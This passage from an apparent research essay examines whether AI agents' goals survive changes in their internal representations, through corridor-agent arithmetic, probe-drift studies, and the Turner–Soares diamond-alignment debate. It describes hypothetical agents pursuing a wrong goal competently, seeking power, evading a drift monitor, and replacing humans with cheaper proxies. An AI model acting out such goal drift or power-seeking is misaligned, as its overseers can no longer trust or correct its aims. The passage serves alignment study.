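Friedl and colleagues' proof assumes that an agent models the world with the same variables as the world. A network that learns its own model may use different variables, and further training can change them. Suppose one part of a network learns to represent and predict the world, while a separate part assigns values to those representations. If the representations change and the part that assigns values does not, the agent might pursue a different goal even though it receives the same observations as before. This is the best candidate for an ontological crisis that is not goal misgeneralization.

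### A goal stated before the model exists

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, described an early version of this problem while trying, like de Blanc, to avoid agents that manipulate their own observations. Ring and Orseau had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent do this. Hibbard proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the states of that model. He compared this to his concern for his dogs, which he believed were resting happily in the kitchen although he could not see or hear them.

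In his notation, the utility of a history of actions and observations, h, is:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here q is the model the agent has learned, and z is a possible history of that model's hidden states. The utility function u_q has a subscript because it refers to the states of one particular model. De Blanc's programmers could read the agent's first model and write utilities for its states. Hibbard's programmers have to state the goal before the agent has learned any model, so they write specifications, such as a description or a picture of a person, which software later matches to structures in the model. Hibbard accepts that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in case a later model contains a match.

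One of his examples has an environment with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent can observe s and v. It gets a utility of 1 whenever it sets one of its action variables equal to the environment variable it does not observe. Once the agent has learned a model with three variables, only r fits this description. The agent can work out r because r always takes the value s had one step earlier. It gains nothing from the delusion box, which would hide s and v and make its estimates of r worse.

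Hibbard notes that the specification would fail if the model had no unobserved variable, or more than one. In a slightly richer environment, the agent might learn the three-variable model first and later discover a fourth variable, also unobserved. The specification would then fit two variables. He expects agents in the physical world to keep learning, and says that the links between specifications and structures may change as the agents learn. He assumes that the utility function includes a matching algorithm, but does not say how the agent should choose a new link.

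The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not choose to modify its utility function. The proof covers only changes that the agent evaluates in advance with its current model. Learning a better model can change what the goal specification means without the agent deciding to change the goal, and the proof does not rule out this kind of change.

### A value head that no longer matches its encoder

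A network's value head has no specification that software could match again. Suppose an agent in a corridor has four parts. An encoder turns each observation into a code, z, made of two numbers. A world model predicts which code will follow each action. A value head multiplies the code by its weights, w, and adds the results:

V(z) = w · z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

A planner simulates sequences of actions in the world model and chooses the one that leads to the highest value. This agent uses its value head to act, whereas the CoinRun agent used its critic only during training.

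The agent learned to go to the right-hand end, and its head has the weights (0, 1). Its programmers then retrain the encoder, the world model and the planner to predict more accurately, without any rewards, and leave the head as it was. Accurate prediction does not depend on which coordinate stands for which end, so the new codes may come out swapped:

| | Code of left end | Code of right end | Head | Value of left end | Value of right end |
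|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Encoder retrained, head unchanged | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Head refitted | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The corridor and observations are the same as before. With the unchanged head, the agent correctly identifies its position and predicts the result of each step, and it moves straight to the left-hand end.

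Storing labelled examples works here. If the programmers have kept recordings of both ends, labelled 0 for left and 1 for right, they can pass them through the new encoder and refit the head. The only weights that fit the labels are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the agent goes right again.

Suppose the new encoder also has a third coordinate, which is 1 if a door in the end wall is open and 0 if it is shut. The door was shut in every labelled recording, so the left end always had the code (0, 1, 0) and the right end (1, 0, 0). A head with weights (1, 0, c) therefore fits the labels for any number c. If someone opens the door at the left end, the code for that end becomes (0, 1, 1) and its value becomes c. If c is greater than 1, the agent will prefer the left end to the right end, which has a value of 1.

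Ordinary training on the recordings would not determine c. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the third input was always zero, so c would keep its starting value, or shrink to zero if the programmers penalized large weights. Either way, how the agent treats open doors would depend on a detail of the training procedure.

### Translating old values and extending them

After the swap, the new codes contain all the old distinctions, so the values only need translating. If each new code is z′ = Mz, where M is an invertible matrix, the agent can compute V(M⁻¹z′) and give every situation the value it had before. The programmers can find M without labels by passing the same observations through the old and new encoders and comparing the results.

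The formula also works if V is more complicated than a weighted sum, as it usually is in practice. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent called MR.Q, whose value head is a small neural network. Replacing that network with a weighted sum lowered the agent's average reward on 28 simulated robotics tasks by about 580 points out of a maximum of 1,000.

Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, tried this kind of translation on CarRacing, a driving game. They split trained networks into an encoder and a controller, which chooses the actions, and joined encoders to controllers from other training runs. In the simplest comparison, both runs had the same task and green background and differed only in their random seed. The combined agents scored 175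 points on average, with a standard deviation of 304. The researchers then fitted a map between the two encoders, consisting of a matrix and a constant shift, and the average rose to 822, with a standard deviation of 62, comparable to agents whose parts had trained together. The encoders had evidently learned to represent much the same information in different ways.

The map also preserved what the controllers had learned to do. When the researchers joined controllers from a version of the game with a lower target speed to encoders from other runs, the combined agents scored 148 on that version without the map and 764 with it. The map worked less well in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, where the combined agents did much worse than ordinary ones. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that a slight mismatch between the codes is enough to cause a crash.

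No such map can determine the value of an open door. The programmers could map each new code to an old one by dropping the third coordinate, which amounts to setting c to 0. This would preserve all the old values and make the agent indifferent to whether a door is open. The programmers may want that, but it doesn't follow from the old values. Someone has to decide whether an open door matters, or leave that to the training procedure.

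Another option is to keep the old encoder. The agent's observations have not changed, so the old encoder and the old head can still assign values to them, while the new encoder handles prediction. This resembles Wei Dai's account of people who learn physics but keep their everyday concepts for their values. But the agent cannot value anything that only the new encoder can distinguish. A planner also has to evaluate future situations, for which it has only predicted codes in the new format, so the world model would have to predict observations as well, or the programmers would still need a map from new codes to old ones.

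### Whether training also updates the head

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that the codes swapped only because the head was left out of the training. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) explains that in most reinforcement learning, training corrections pass through the head into the encoder, so the two learn together. If the codes for the two ends began to drift towards each other's positions, the head would start to give wrong values, and training on the rewards would correct the head, the encoder or both long before the swap was complete.

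This is a good reply for networks that train in this way and are still receiving rewards. But several recent designs separate the parts on purpose. MR.Q trains its encoder to predict rewards, the next code and the end of the episode. Its value head and policy train separately, on codes from a copy of the encoder that is replaced only at intervals, because learning is easier when the inputs stay fixed. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) uses a reward model that scores situations as the agent's world model encodes them. The researchers update the reward model less often than the world model, to stabilize learning, and do not let its errors change the world model. Between its updates, the reward model receives codes from an encoder that has since changed. This is a mild form of the situation in the corridor, although the gaps between updates are probably too short for a swap.

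Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) went further in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*. Their robot agent, MPAIL2, receives no external reward and has to infer one from recordings of a person operating the robot. Its encoder and world model learn only to predict the codes of later observations. A separate reward head learns to score the recordings above the robot's own past behaviour, and a planner uses the reward and value heads to choose actions. So, like the corridor agent, MPAIL2 acts on values computed from an encoder that was trained without regard to those values.

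The encoder's changes did not stop the robot from learning. In under 40 minutes of training from scratch, it learned to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, succeeding in 82% of trials at its best saved checkpoint. Success had fallen to 68% by the last checkpoint, and the experiment does not show whether changes in the encoder contributed to the decline. The heads could adapt to the changing encoder because MPAIL2 stores the original recordings and passes them through the current encoder each time it updates the reward head, so the remedy of storing labelled examples is part of its ordinary training loop.

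Engineers do treat encoder drift as a source of errors. In *VIGOR* (2026), one encoder serves the world model, the value heads and the planner. The researchers train the agent on altered versions of the same images, to make it robust to changes in appearance, and report that this can distort the encoder. The errors then build up as the world model predicts several steps ahead. They add a penalty that keeps the code of a heavily altered image close to the code of a lightly altered one:

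‖ z_heavy / ‖z_heavy‖ − z_light / ‖z_light‖ ‖²

This makes the encoder more consistent across versions of an image, but it would not prevent a swap, because swapping the same coordinates in both codes would leave the penalty unchanged.

The reply about joint training therefore works only if the head has something to learn from, whether rewards or stored recordings. It fails for an agent that keeps learning to predict after its head has stopped learning. Engineers could easily avoid this situation by freezing both parts or refitting the head, so it is more a reason to design agents carefully than evidence that such crises are common.

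In an agent like the CoinRun one, a mismatched critic could do harm only during further training, when rewards would probably correct it. The critic also has some influence over the experience that could correct it. Garcin and colleagues found that it steers policy updates so that the agent collects data useful for the critic's learning.

### Whether this is distribution shift inside the network

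Another reply is that even if the head stays the same while the encoder changes, the head's inputs have shifted, because those inputs are the encoder's codes. The head is then a small network with fixed weights that responds badly to an input shift, much as the CoinRun agent did when the coin moved.

This description fits the open door but not the swap. The head receives the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both before and after the encoder changes, and if the agent visits both ends equally often, the frequencies of the codes also stay the same. But each code now stands for a different situation, so the head should give it a different value. Statisticians distinguish between covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not, and concept shift, in which the correct answer for a given input changes. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a covariate shift, while the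 swap is a concept shift for the head.

A monitor that looked for unfamiliar codes would find none after the swap. More varied training for the head would not help either, because the correct value of (0, 1) is 1 before the swap and 0 after it. Any fixed head that was right before the swap is therefore wrong after it. In CoinRun, by contrast, training could have produced a network that fetched the coin wherever it was, and the goal misgeneralized because training produced a different network.

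The defender is right about the open door, though. Many heads fit the labelled recordings but disagree about a code that none of those recordings produced, and recordings made with the door open would show which heads are correct. If the refitted agent goes to the wrong end because the door is open, that is ordinary misgeneralization, even though it occurs inside the network.

A change of representation can cause a failure of extension, which has the same cause as goal misgeneralization, or a failure of translation, which has a different one. More varied training would not repair a failed translation, even if a defender of the reduction defined distribution shift broadly enough to include concept shift, as some people do.

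### How far internal codes move

The complete swap makes the arithmetic simple, but it is an extreme case. Most of the recent measurements of how far representations move come from language models. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) defines the drift of a layer as one minus the average cosine between its activity before and after training, for the same inputs:

drift = 1 − E_x[cos(h_before(x), h_after(x))]

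The cosine is 1 if the activity points in the same direction as before and 0 if the new direction is at right angles to the old one. The paper also measures whether the direction that separates two groups of inputs stays the same. A network's activity could drift a lot while that direction changes little, or the reverse. When the paper compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, the two measures agreed closely.

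Reported drift varies widely. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found almost none in models that had undergone only reinforcement learning, with cosines of at least 0.9998. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found more, using a fixed dictionary that breaks model activity into features. Of all the features active before or after training, the share active at both times fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 in the early layers and 0.060 in a late one. The results do not necessarily conflict, since the models differed and a small movement can turn weak features on or off. The dictionary also left about half of the variation in the model's activity unexplained.

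Tsatsos's main experiment tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, still works after more thorough retraining. He trained probes on four base models to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. Many of the safe requests contained the same alarming words as the unsafe ones, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probability that a probe scored an unsafe request above a safe one changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

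A similar calculation for the corridor suggests why moderate rotations may do little harm. If the codes rotate by an angle θ in the less favourable direction, the old head outputs a value of cos θ for the right end and sin θ for the left. At 35 degrees these values are 0.82 and 0.57, so the agent still goes right, and it switches to the left only when the rotation exceeds 45 degrees.

Tsatsos also tested the probes on requests from other sources, where the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes had partly learned to detect the appearance of harm, a proxy for harm itself. A representation that carries over faithfully from one model to the next preserves such proxies too.

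In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes that matched a model at one point in its training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Undoing a rotation corrected only about half of the drift, and correcting all of it required a more complicated map. The paper distinguishes this drift from representation collapse, in which even newly trained probes lose accuracy because the information is gone. A collapse would be worse for an agent's goal than a swap, since no map could restore the old values.

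### A monitor's reading and an agent's goal

People use these probes to monitor the model, but the model never uses their output, so a stale probe gives wrong readings without affecting the model's behavior. The model's later layers do take the changed activity as input, but they have usually trained along with the earlier layers. A stale probe is therefore not evidence that the model's goal has changed.

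It does suggest what could happen to a value head in the same position, and the result might be worse. A probe at chance level is merely useless, but a value head whose outputs had become unrelated to its original values would still rank some situations above others, and a competent planner would pursue the highest-ranked one. This resembles the AI on Armstrong's list that has a scrambled utility function but can still influence the result.

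This failure also requires the agent to stay competent, so it is harder to produce than a stale probe. In Ricciardi and colleagues' driving experiment, the whole controller came from another training run. Without the map, some combinations scored close to zero. This looks more like bad driving than skilled pursuit of another goal, although the researchers measured only the score. For the agent to pursue the wrong goal skilfully, its planner has to adapt to the new codes while its value head does not.

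*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) reports an experiment with something close to an outdated value head. Chu trained a language model using a standard reward model and a small additional network that adjusts the reward based on an encoding of the prompt and response. The additional network's weights stayed fixed while the language model trained. The encodings came from a frozen copy of the language model in one version and from the model as it changed in the other.

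Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the additional network's output was 0.002 with the frozen copy and 0.087 with the changing model. On a test of instruction following judged by another AI, the trained models had win rates of 90.8% with the frozen copy and 87.1% with the changing model. The same training algorithm without the additional network reached 84.3%, so the network still helped when it read the changing codes, but by less than half as much as with the frozen copy.

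That is far from a reversed goal, but the goal had little opportunity to change in this experiment. The main reward came from a separate model. The adjustment had a weight of 0.3, and Chu designed it to leave the best policy unchanged. The result also comes from only one comparison by one author.

By Chu's bound, a changing encoder can change the output of such a network by at most L‖h_t − h₀‖, where h₀ and h_t are the original and current encodings and L measures how sensitive the network is to its input. In the corridor, L is 1 and the swap moves each code by √2, or about 1.41. Each end's value changes by 1, which is within the bound but enough to reverse the agent's preference. Such a bound guarantees that the agent will still prefer one situation to another only if the bound is less than half the difference between their original values.

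### Representations that flip during a conversation

A network that takes earlier events into account can also encode the same question differently without further training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Google's language model Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions, each paired with both possible answers. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated true answers from false ones. To keep this direction from merely tracking the answers the model would give, they included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day", so the model gave wrong answers.

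They then put long conversations before the questions. One was about whether the model was conscious. In another, the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Lampinen and colleagues measured how well the direction still separated the answers:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the score along the "true" direction, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the true and false answers to question qᵢ. For general questions, the margin stayed positive. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative, so the false answers now looked true. The model's own answers changed as well:

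| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The margin flipped even though another model had written these conversations and the researchers only replayed them. In a scripted argument between two models, the margin went back and forth as Gemma took each side. Explicitly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and do not claim that its beliefs have changed.

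This weakens the argument that a network with fixed weights cannot change how it represents things. But the conversation is a new input, so the representations did not change while the inputs stayed the same. The case also differs from the corridor agent with its outdated head, because the model's answers changed along with its internal activity, and the researchers' probe failed instead.

A further experiment came closer to testing how the model uses its internal representations. The researchers found that pushing the model's activity in a particular direction before it answered made it more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made the model more likely to answer "no", while after the consciousness conversation the push had roughly its original effect. An intervention meant to steer a model can therefore have the opposite effect later in a conversation.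 The researchers note that this does not show whether the truth direction they studied earlier causes the model's answers, because they measured that direction at a different point in the text.

None of these studies, and no other known experiment, directly tests whether a change in an agent's internal codes gave it a different goal. A test could start by training a planning agent like MPAIL2 to prefer some objects in a maze to others. Researchers would then stop updating the reward and value heads, set aside the recordings, and let the encoder, world model and planner keep learning to predict in the same mazes. Offering the agent pairs of objects, as Brown and Young did, could show whether its preferences had changed. If the agent still took efficient routes but chose different objects, and refitting the heads on the old recordings restored its original choices, its goal would have failed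 to translate to the new codes. If it could no longer reach any object efficiently, it would have lost capability.

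## The diamond-seeking agent: a dispute about what survives new concepts

Without an experiment of this kind, the most detailed arguments about whether a learned goal survives new concepts concern an imaginary agent. In October 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner described in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* how ordinary training might produce an AI that wants diamonds while it is still unintelligent and keeps wanting them after it becomes very intelligent. He chose diamonds to avoid the harder question of what people value. He did not expect events to follow his story, and he thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language models than from the robot he described.

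Programmers wrote the definition of diamond for LessWrong's diamond-making agents. Turner's agent has to learn what to pursue from rewards and keeps learning new concepts afterwards, so it is the kind of agent the reduction claim is about.

### Values as learned influences

Turner tells the story in terms of shard theory, which he, Quintin Pope and others developed. In this theory, a value is a learned influence on decisions, called a shard, that is active only in certain contexts. Turner's example is a person who wants pretzels when near a bag of them but not otherwise. In this account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, rather than being the agent's main goal, so an agent that earns rewards in many situations ends up with many shards. These begin as reflexes, such as approaching a visible diamond. Later they also make the agent favour plans that it predicts will lead to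 diamonds.

In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Pope described human values as both a tendency to think of certain plans and a preference for some plans over others. For example, someone whose mother is in a burning building thinks of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. If networks have values in both forms, new concepts could damage a goal by changing which plans the agent thinks of, even if it would still rank any two plans as before.

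The evidence for shard theory in AI is limited. Turner found weak to moderate support in videos from a paper on goal misgeneralization. One commenter objected that the theory starts with simple reflexes and ends with influences that plan and negotiate, but explains little about how the reflexes develop into those influences. Turner agreed that this gap was substantial. The gap matters here because the agent would acquire many of its new concepts during that transition.

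### How the agent comes to want diamonds

The parts of Turner's story that concern concepts have three steps:

1. A large network learns to predict text, images and other data, and forms a concept of diamond along the way. It then learns to control a robot by imitating recordings of people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.
2. The robot earns a reward for approaching diamonds and a penalty for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that is not a diamond. The simplest change to the network that fits these rewards is probably a tendency to approach when its diamond concept is active.
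3. The tasks become harder, from walking across a room to winning chess games and solving mazes. Each ends with a diamond and a reward. The network keeps learning to predict its observations throughout.

The first step relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that many different learners will arrive at the same high-level concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. One commenter thought Turner vastly overestimated how natural the concept of diamond is.

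The second step is a standard precaution against goal misgeneralization. Turner deliberately separates diamonds from the things that resemble them, whereas the coin and the end wall in CoinRun always appeared together. He also passes on a suggestion to put a label reading "diamond" under each diamond, so that the network's diamond concept responds more strongly. This could backfire, as the word "happy" did in Armstrong's example of smiling faces, because the agent might learn to approach the label. To prevent this, the training would also need labels without diamonds.

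Turner thinks this method avoids having to define a diamond. The agent's tendency to approach grows with the activation of its diamond concept, so nobody has to specify a minimum purity or the permitted arrangements of atoms. A diamond made of carbon-14 would attract the agent to whatever degree it activated the concept. The goal could therefore never become undefined, though it might differ from what the designers would have wanted. That difference hardly matters for this project, because Turner is satisfied if the agent makes plenty of typical diamonds. He expects such stories to be harder to tell about human values.

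### How continued reward might protect the concept

As the agent keeps learning, it may form advanced concepts that no person has, and these could replace its diamond concept in guiding its decisions. Turner argues that continued reward makes this less likely, because the diamond concept already guides the agent to rewards and each new reward strengthens that concept's influence.

A small model shows how this could work. Let d be 1 when the diamond concept is active and n be 1 when a new concept is active, and suppose that both are active whenever a diamond is present. The agent approaches with probability

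p = σ(a·d + b·n)

where σ turns any number into a probability, and a and b are the strengths of the two influences. If approaching a diamond earns a reward of 1, training changes both a and b in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an untrained agent that approaches half the time, but only about 0.01 for an agent that already approaches 99% of the time. A concept that appears late therefore gains influence about 25 times more slowly at first than one that was there from the start.

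Suppose the new concept appears after the diamond concept alone has brought the agent to 99%, which requires a to be about 4.6. After further training has brought the agent to 99.9%, a is about 5.75 and b about 1.15, so the diamond concept still supplies 83% of the total influence. The agent would approach 99.7% of objects that activate only the diamond concept, 76% of those that activate only the new concept, and 50% of those that activate neither.

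This supports the modest version of Turner's claim, that continued reward stops the agent from acting *exclusively* on the new concepts. The new concepts still gain some influence, and the result depends on the old concept having come first. A commenter doubted that the order would matter much in very large networks, because each training step strengthens every input that would have helped, and a large network may end up supporting all the explanations that fit its data, not just the earliest. The commenter said Turner's position was in effect a claim about ontological shifts, and found it too good to be true. Turner replied that seeming too good to be true was not a reason for it to fail. Neither had measurements to settle the question.

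The model also assumes that the old and new concepts fit the rewards equally well. If the diamond concept also responds to glass copies but the new one does not, penalties for approaching the copies will reduce a and leave b unchanged. The new concept will then gradually take over, making the agent better at finding diamonds. This improvement depends on accurate rewards. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that the people giving the rewards would make systematic mistakes, and that influences which fitted those mistakes would grow at the expense of the intended one. A more advanced concept could then fit the rewards better while identifying diamonds less accurately.

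Another commenter expected the agent to learn many slightly different interpretations of "diamond". It would probably prefer polished, well-cut stones to giant slabs of pure diamond, because the people rewarding it would think of diamonds as jewellery. If the agent later learned chemistry, its concept could split into "jewel" and "carbon crystal", much as the concept of a key did. The difference would matter if slabs took the fewest resources to make.

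### Where the agent is when it is near a diamond

One of Turner's five open questions is how to avoid a "catastrophic ontological shift" when the agent suddenly understands itself much better. In his example, the agent first models itself as a robot with a body, then realizes that it is running on computers spread across a server farm. He asks whether its earlier value of being near diamonds would still become active in the right situations. He expected more thinking to resolve the question. A commenter considered it one of the two hardest on his list.

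The answer depends on how the network encodes "near me":

| What "near me" comes to mean | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Near the robot's body | Brings diamonds to the robot | As before |
| Near the computers | Fills the server farm with diamonds | Still many diamonds |
| Nothing, because the agent no longer has a single location | Pursues its other values, such as gaining power | Possibly few diamonds |

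Recordings of the training would support the first meaning, because the rewards came when the body approached a diamond and the computers never moved. But if the policy relies on a signal for the distance between "me" and the diamond, and the world model starts to locate "me" at the server farm, the agent will value having the server farm close to a diamond. This would be a failure of translation, like the swapped codes in the corridor. If the agent later controlled a hundred robots at once, the recordings would no longer be enough to settle what "me" means, since the agent had only one body in all of them.

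Wei Dai had described a similar difficulty in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. A person can be selfish by treating the object labelled "SELF" in their world model differently from the others. An AI that models the world as microscopic particles has no such label, so it would need a detailed description of itself to be selfish.

The last row of the table looks like goal misgeneralization from the outside, because a competent agent pursues power instead of diamonds. Yet the room, the robot and the diamonds could be exactly as they were in training. If whatever taught the agent about its computers counts as a new input, the case does involve an input shift, but training in more kinds of maze still would not prevent the failure. Telling the agent where its network runs before it learned to value diamonds might prevent it, because the agent would then have less reason to change its concept of itself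 later. That would also be a kind of varied training, but the designers would have to vary what the agent knows about itself as well as what it encounters.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied to Turner the same month. He thought training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent robot, and that tasks hard enough to require real thinking would also reward goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He added that even the goals related to diamonds would probably include glittering things, stones cut in particular styles, and being near diamonds rather than having them exist.

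Soares expected these goals to cause the most trouble once the agent began to reflect on them, because the outcome would depend on how it resolved conflicts between them. He gave the example of someone who enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but it may not be the one that survives reflection. The agent might therefore end up filling the universe with something other than diamond.

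Turner asked why the agent would value glittering things instead of diamonds when it could value both. His story allows for many other values as long as the one for diamonds is strong. An agent that decides mainly by asking which plan leads to more diamonds would reject a plan to adopt a goal that leads to none. He agreed that reflection can remove a value, but thought this happened for understandable reasons, such as a direct conflict with other powerful values. He also said he had never claimed to solve the original problem of building an AI that definitely maximizes diamond.

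The worries raised about Turner's story involve different failures:

| Worry | When the goal goes wrong | Does it require new concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent values glitter, cut stones or nearness | Early in training | No |
| Harder tasks create competing goals | Later in training | No |
| The rewards contain systematic mistakes | From early in training | No |
| Reflection favours another value | When the agent resolves its conflicts | Not necessarily |
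| Advanced concepts displace "diamond" | As the agent keeps learning | Yes |
| "Near me" changes its meaning | When the agent understands itself better | Yes |

Most of the exchange between Soares and Turner is therefore about which goals the agent acquires and which of them prevail, and they could have had it even if the agent's ontology never changed. The glittering stones are a standard case of goal misgeneralization. Turner accepted that the value for diamonds might not form properly and considered this one of the main ways his story could fail, but he thought fairly simple measures could plausibly prevent it.

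Reflection is harder to classify, since an agent could learn the right goal, keep the concept it depends on and still give the goal up. One commenter proposed treating reflection as just another context. If designers rewarded the agent for concluding, while reflecting, that it wants more diamonds, the value should become active there too. On this view, abandoning diamonds on reflection would be a failure to generalize from mazes to self-examination. Another commenter thought the values most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or gaining power, would control reflection. The agent would then treat its other values as quirks to plan around, like an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it. In that case, even a strong attraction to diamonds in mazes would be weak evidence about whether the agent would keep the goal.

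Turner's argument that the agent would protect its goal is convincing as long as the agent still evaluates plans with its original concept of diamond. But like Hibbard's proof, it covers only changes that the agent can recognize in advance as a loss. If a new concept has already replaced the original, the agent will judge its plans by the new one and may see nothing to correct.

Turner anticipated part of this problem. His agent tests updates on copies of itself, rejects changes it cannot interpret, and returns to an earlier version if it notices that its values have drifted. He acknowledged that the agent would go back only if it still wanted to. Pope's later remarks on AXRP suggest another difficulty, since he did not expect deep learning systems to develop a good introspective understanding of how they work. Turner's agent could also examine its own weights, so it would not have to depend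 on introspection alone. Still, a test on familiar situations would detect that the agent had started avoiding diamonds, but not a disagreement about objects the agent had never thought to test.

### Why gradual learning might prevent a crisis

A third position is that networks avoid ontological crises because they never switch from one ontology to another. One of the developers of shard theory argued in an online comment that people and AI systems have a distribution over many possible ontologies and use whichever seems appropriate at the time. Learning quantum mechanics extends this distribution without removing everyday concepts. Because this happens continuously throughout learning, existing values can usually adapt. The commenter offered this to explain why people seem to suffer little from ontological crises, even though evolution could not have prepared them for quantum mechanics.

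One way to write the idea is:

V(s) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ | s) · Vᵢ(s)

Here P(Oᵢ | s) is the probability that the agent uses ontology Oᵢ in situation s, and Vᵢ(s) is the value it gives the situation in that ontology. If the agent uses a new ontology only 1% of the time, it can misjudge values badly in that ontology and still decide well on average, provided the errors are not enormous. This gives it time to learn the new values by describing the same situations in both ontologies.

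But a wider distribution alone does not give the agent values for the new ontology. Moving to the new ontology slowly helps the agent translate its old values, but it doesn't determine how to extend them to distinctions that exist only in the new ontology, such as between diamonds made from different forms of carbon. Small steps can also add up to an ambiguous goal, as Armstrong warned.

The same comment describes how people might extend their values. Someone whose values give little guidance on which charity to support might consider utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being. They check whether it conflicts with their values in familiar cases. If it does, they modify it, restrict it to the new questions or reject it. This protects their judgments about familiar cases, but several principles could pass the same test and recommend different charities.

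The gradual account also requires an agent's values to keep updating as it learns new concepts. Pope noted on AXRP that the human brain's reward system is active throughout life, whereas developers usually trained language models to predict text first and added some reinforcement learning only later. He said recent research that combined the two from the start brought AI training closer to what the brain does. Turner's agent, like a human, keeps receiving rewards while it learns new concepts. The human example is therefore more encouraging for such agents than for a network whose value head has stopped learning while its encoder keeps changing.

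### What people actually do

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* suggests another reason why people seem to cope so well. They keep their everyday world model alongside physics. Dai contrasts them with an imagined robot that collects spare change around the house. When a prankster replaces its everyday world model with one based on particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function takes coins and other everyday objects as inputs, and the new model doesn't supply them.

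Both accounts fit the observation that people can study physics without losing their values, but they differ on whether those values have adapted to the new ontology. Dai's version seems more accurate here, because someone who knows a lot of physics still could not tell from a list of particles and their velocities whether a person was in pain. The idea that people choose an appropriate ontology for each situation fits this only if they nearly always choose the everyday one when deciding what matters. In that case, gradual learning has not adapted their values to physics, because they have never needed physics for those decisions.

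Dai doubted that this strategy would keep working in a future with unusual kinds of minds, people who exist as huge numbers of copies, or groups of minds with no clear boundaries between individuals. Suppose someone wants every person's views to count equally, and one person then makes a million copies of themselves. The everyday concept of a person does not determine whether the copies should share one vote or have a million. Commenters on his post disagreed about whether such problems already exist. One had no difficulty applying morality in daily life, while another pointed to the question of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain in a way that matters morally.

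Another commenter speculated that people's values and ontology develop together in childhood and early adulthood, after which their values become harder to change. This would reconcile the two accounts, because gradual adaptation would describe younger people, who revise their values, and Dai's heuristics would describe older people, who add new heuristics instead. It also suggests that the order of learning matters. A network that learned most of its concepts after its values had become fixed would resemble an adult, but if training overwrote its old concepts, it could not fall back on them as an adult can.

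### When concepts change quickly

The argument from gradual learning is weakest when concepts change faster than values can adapt. Turner's open question is about "jumps" in the agent's understanding of itself, so not all shard theorists assume that every important change will be slow. Engineers can also replace a network's encoder all at once, as the prankster replaced the robot's world model, and a language model can encode the same question differently after a single conversation.

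People's experience of abrupt change is hard to interpret. Dai doubted that losing faith in God is a severe ontological crisis, because the new picture of the world is much like the old one with the gods removed. A commenter replied that the loss could still be drastic for someone who had put God's wishes above everything else, since considerations they had always ignored would suddenly be all that mattered. Another commenter reported becoming depressed after giving up the belief that the universe has meaning, and recovering after about two weeks. If that is typical, people can rebuild their values fairly quickly after a sudden change, but they still have their emotions, their friends and most of their everyday concepts while they do it.

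More recent arguments concern how far an AI's concepts will eventually depart from human ones. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a pessimistic view that it attributes to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, an AI's internal ontology may be unable to represent human concepts faithfully. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would then care about its own concept of "humans", and might replace people with something that fitted that concept but needed fewer resources. The AI's concept could differ from ours from the beginning, so this danger does not require an ontological crisis.

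In an online discussion of this view, one participant said that it sounded like a failure to generalize. Another partly agreed but preferred the word "malgeneralization", because the system would generalize well, just not in the way people wanted. Most researchers already mean something close to this by "goal misgeneralization", so the disagreement is mostly about the word.

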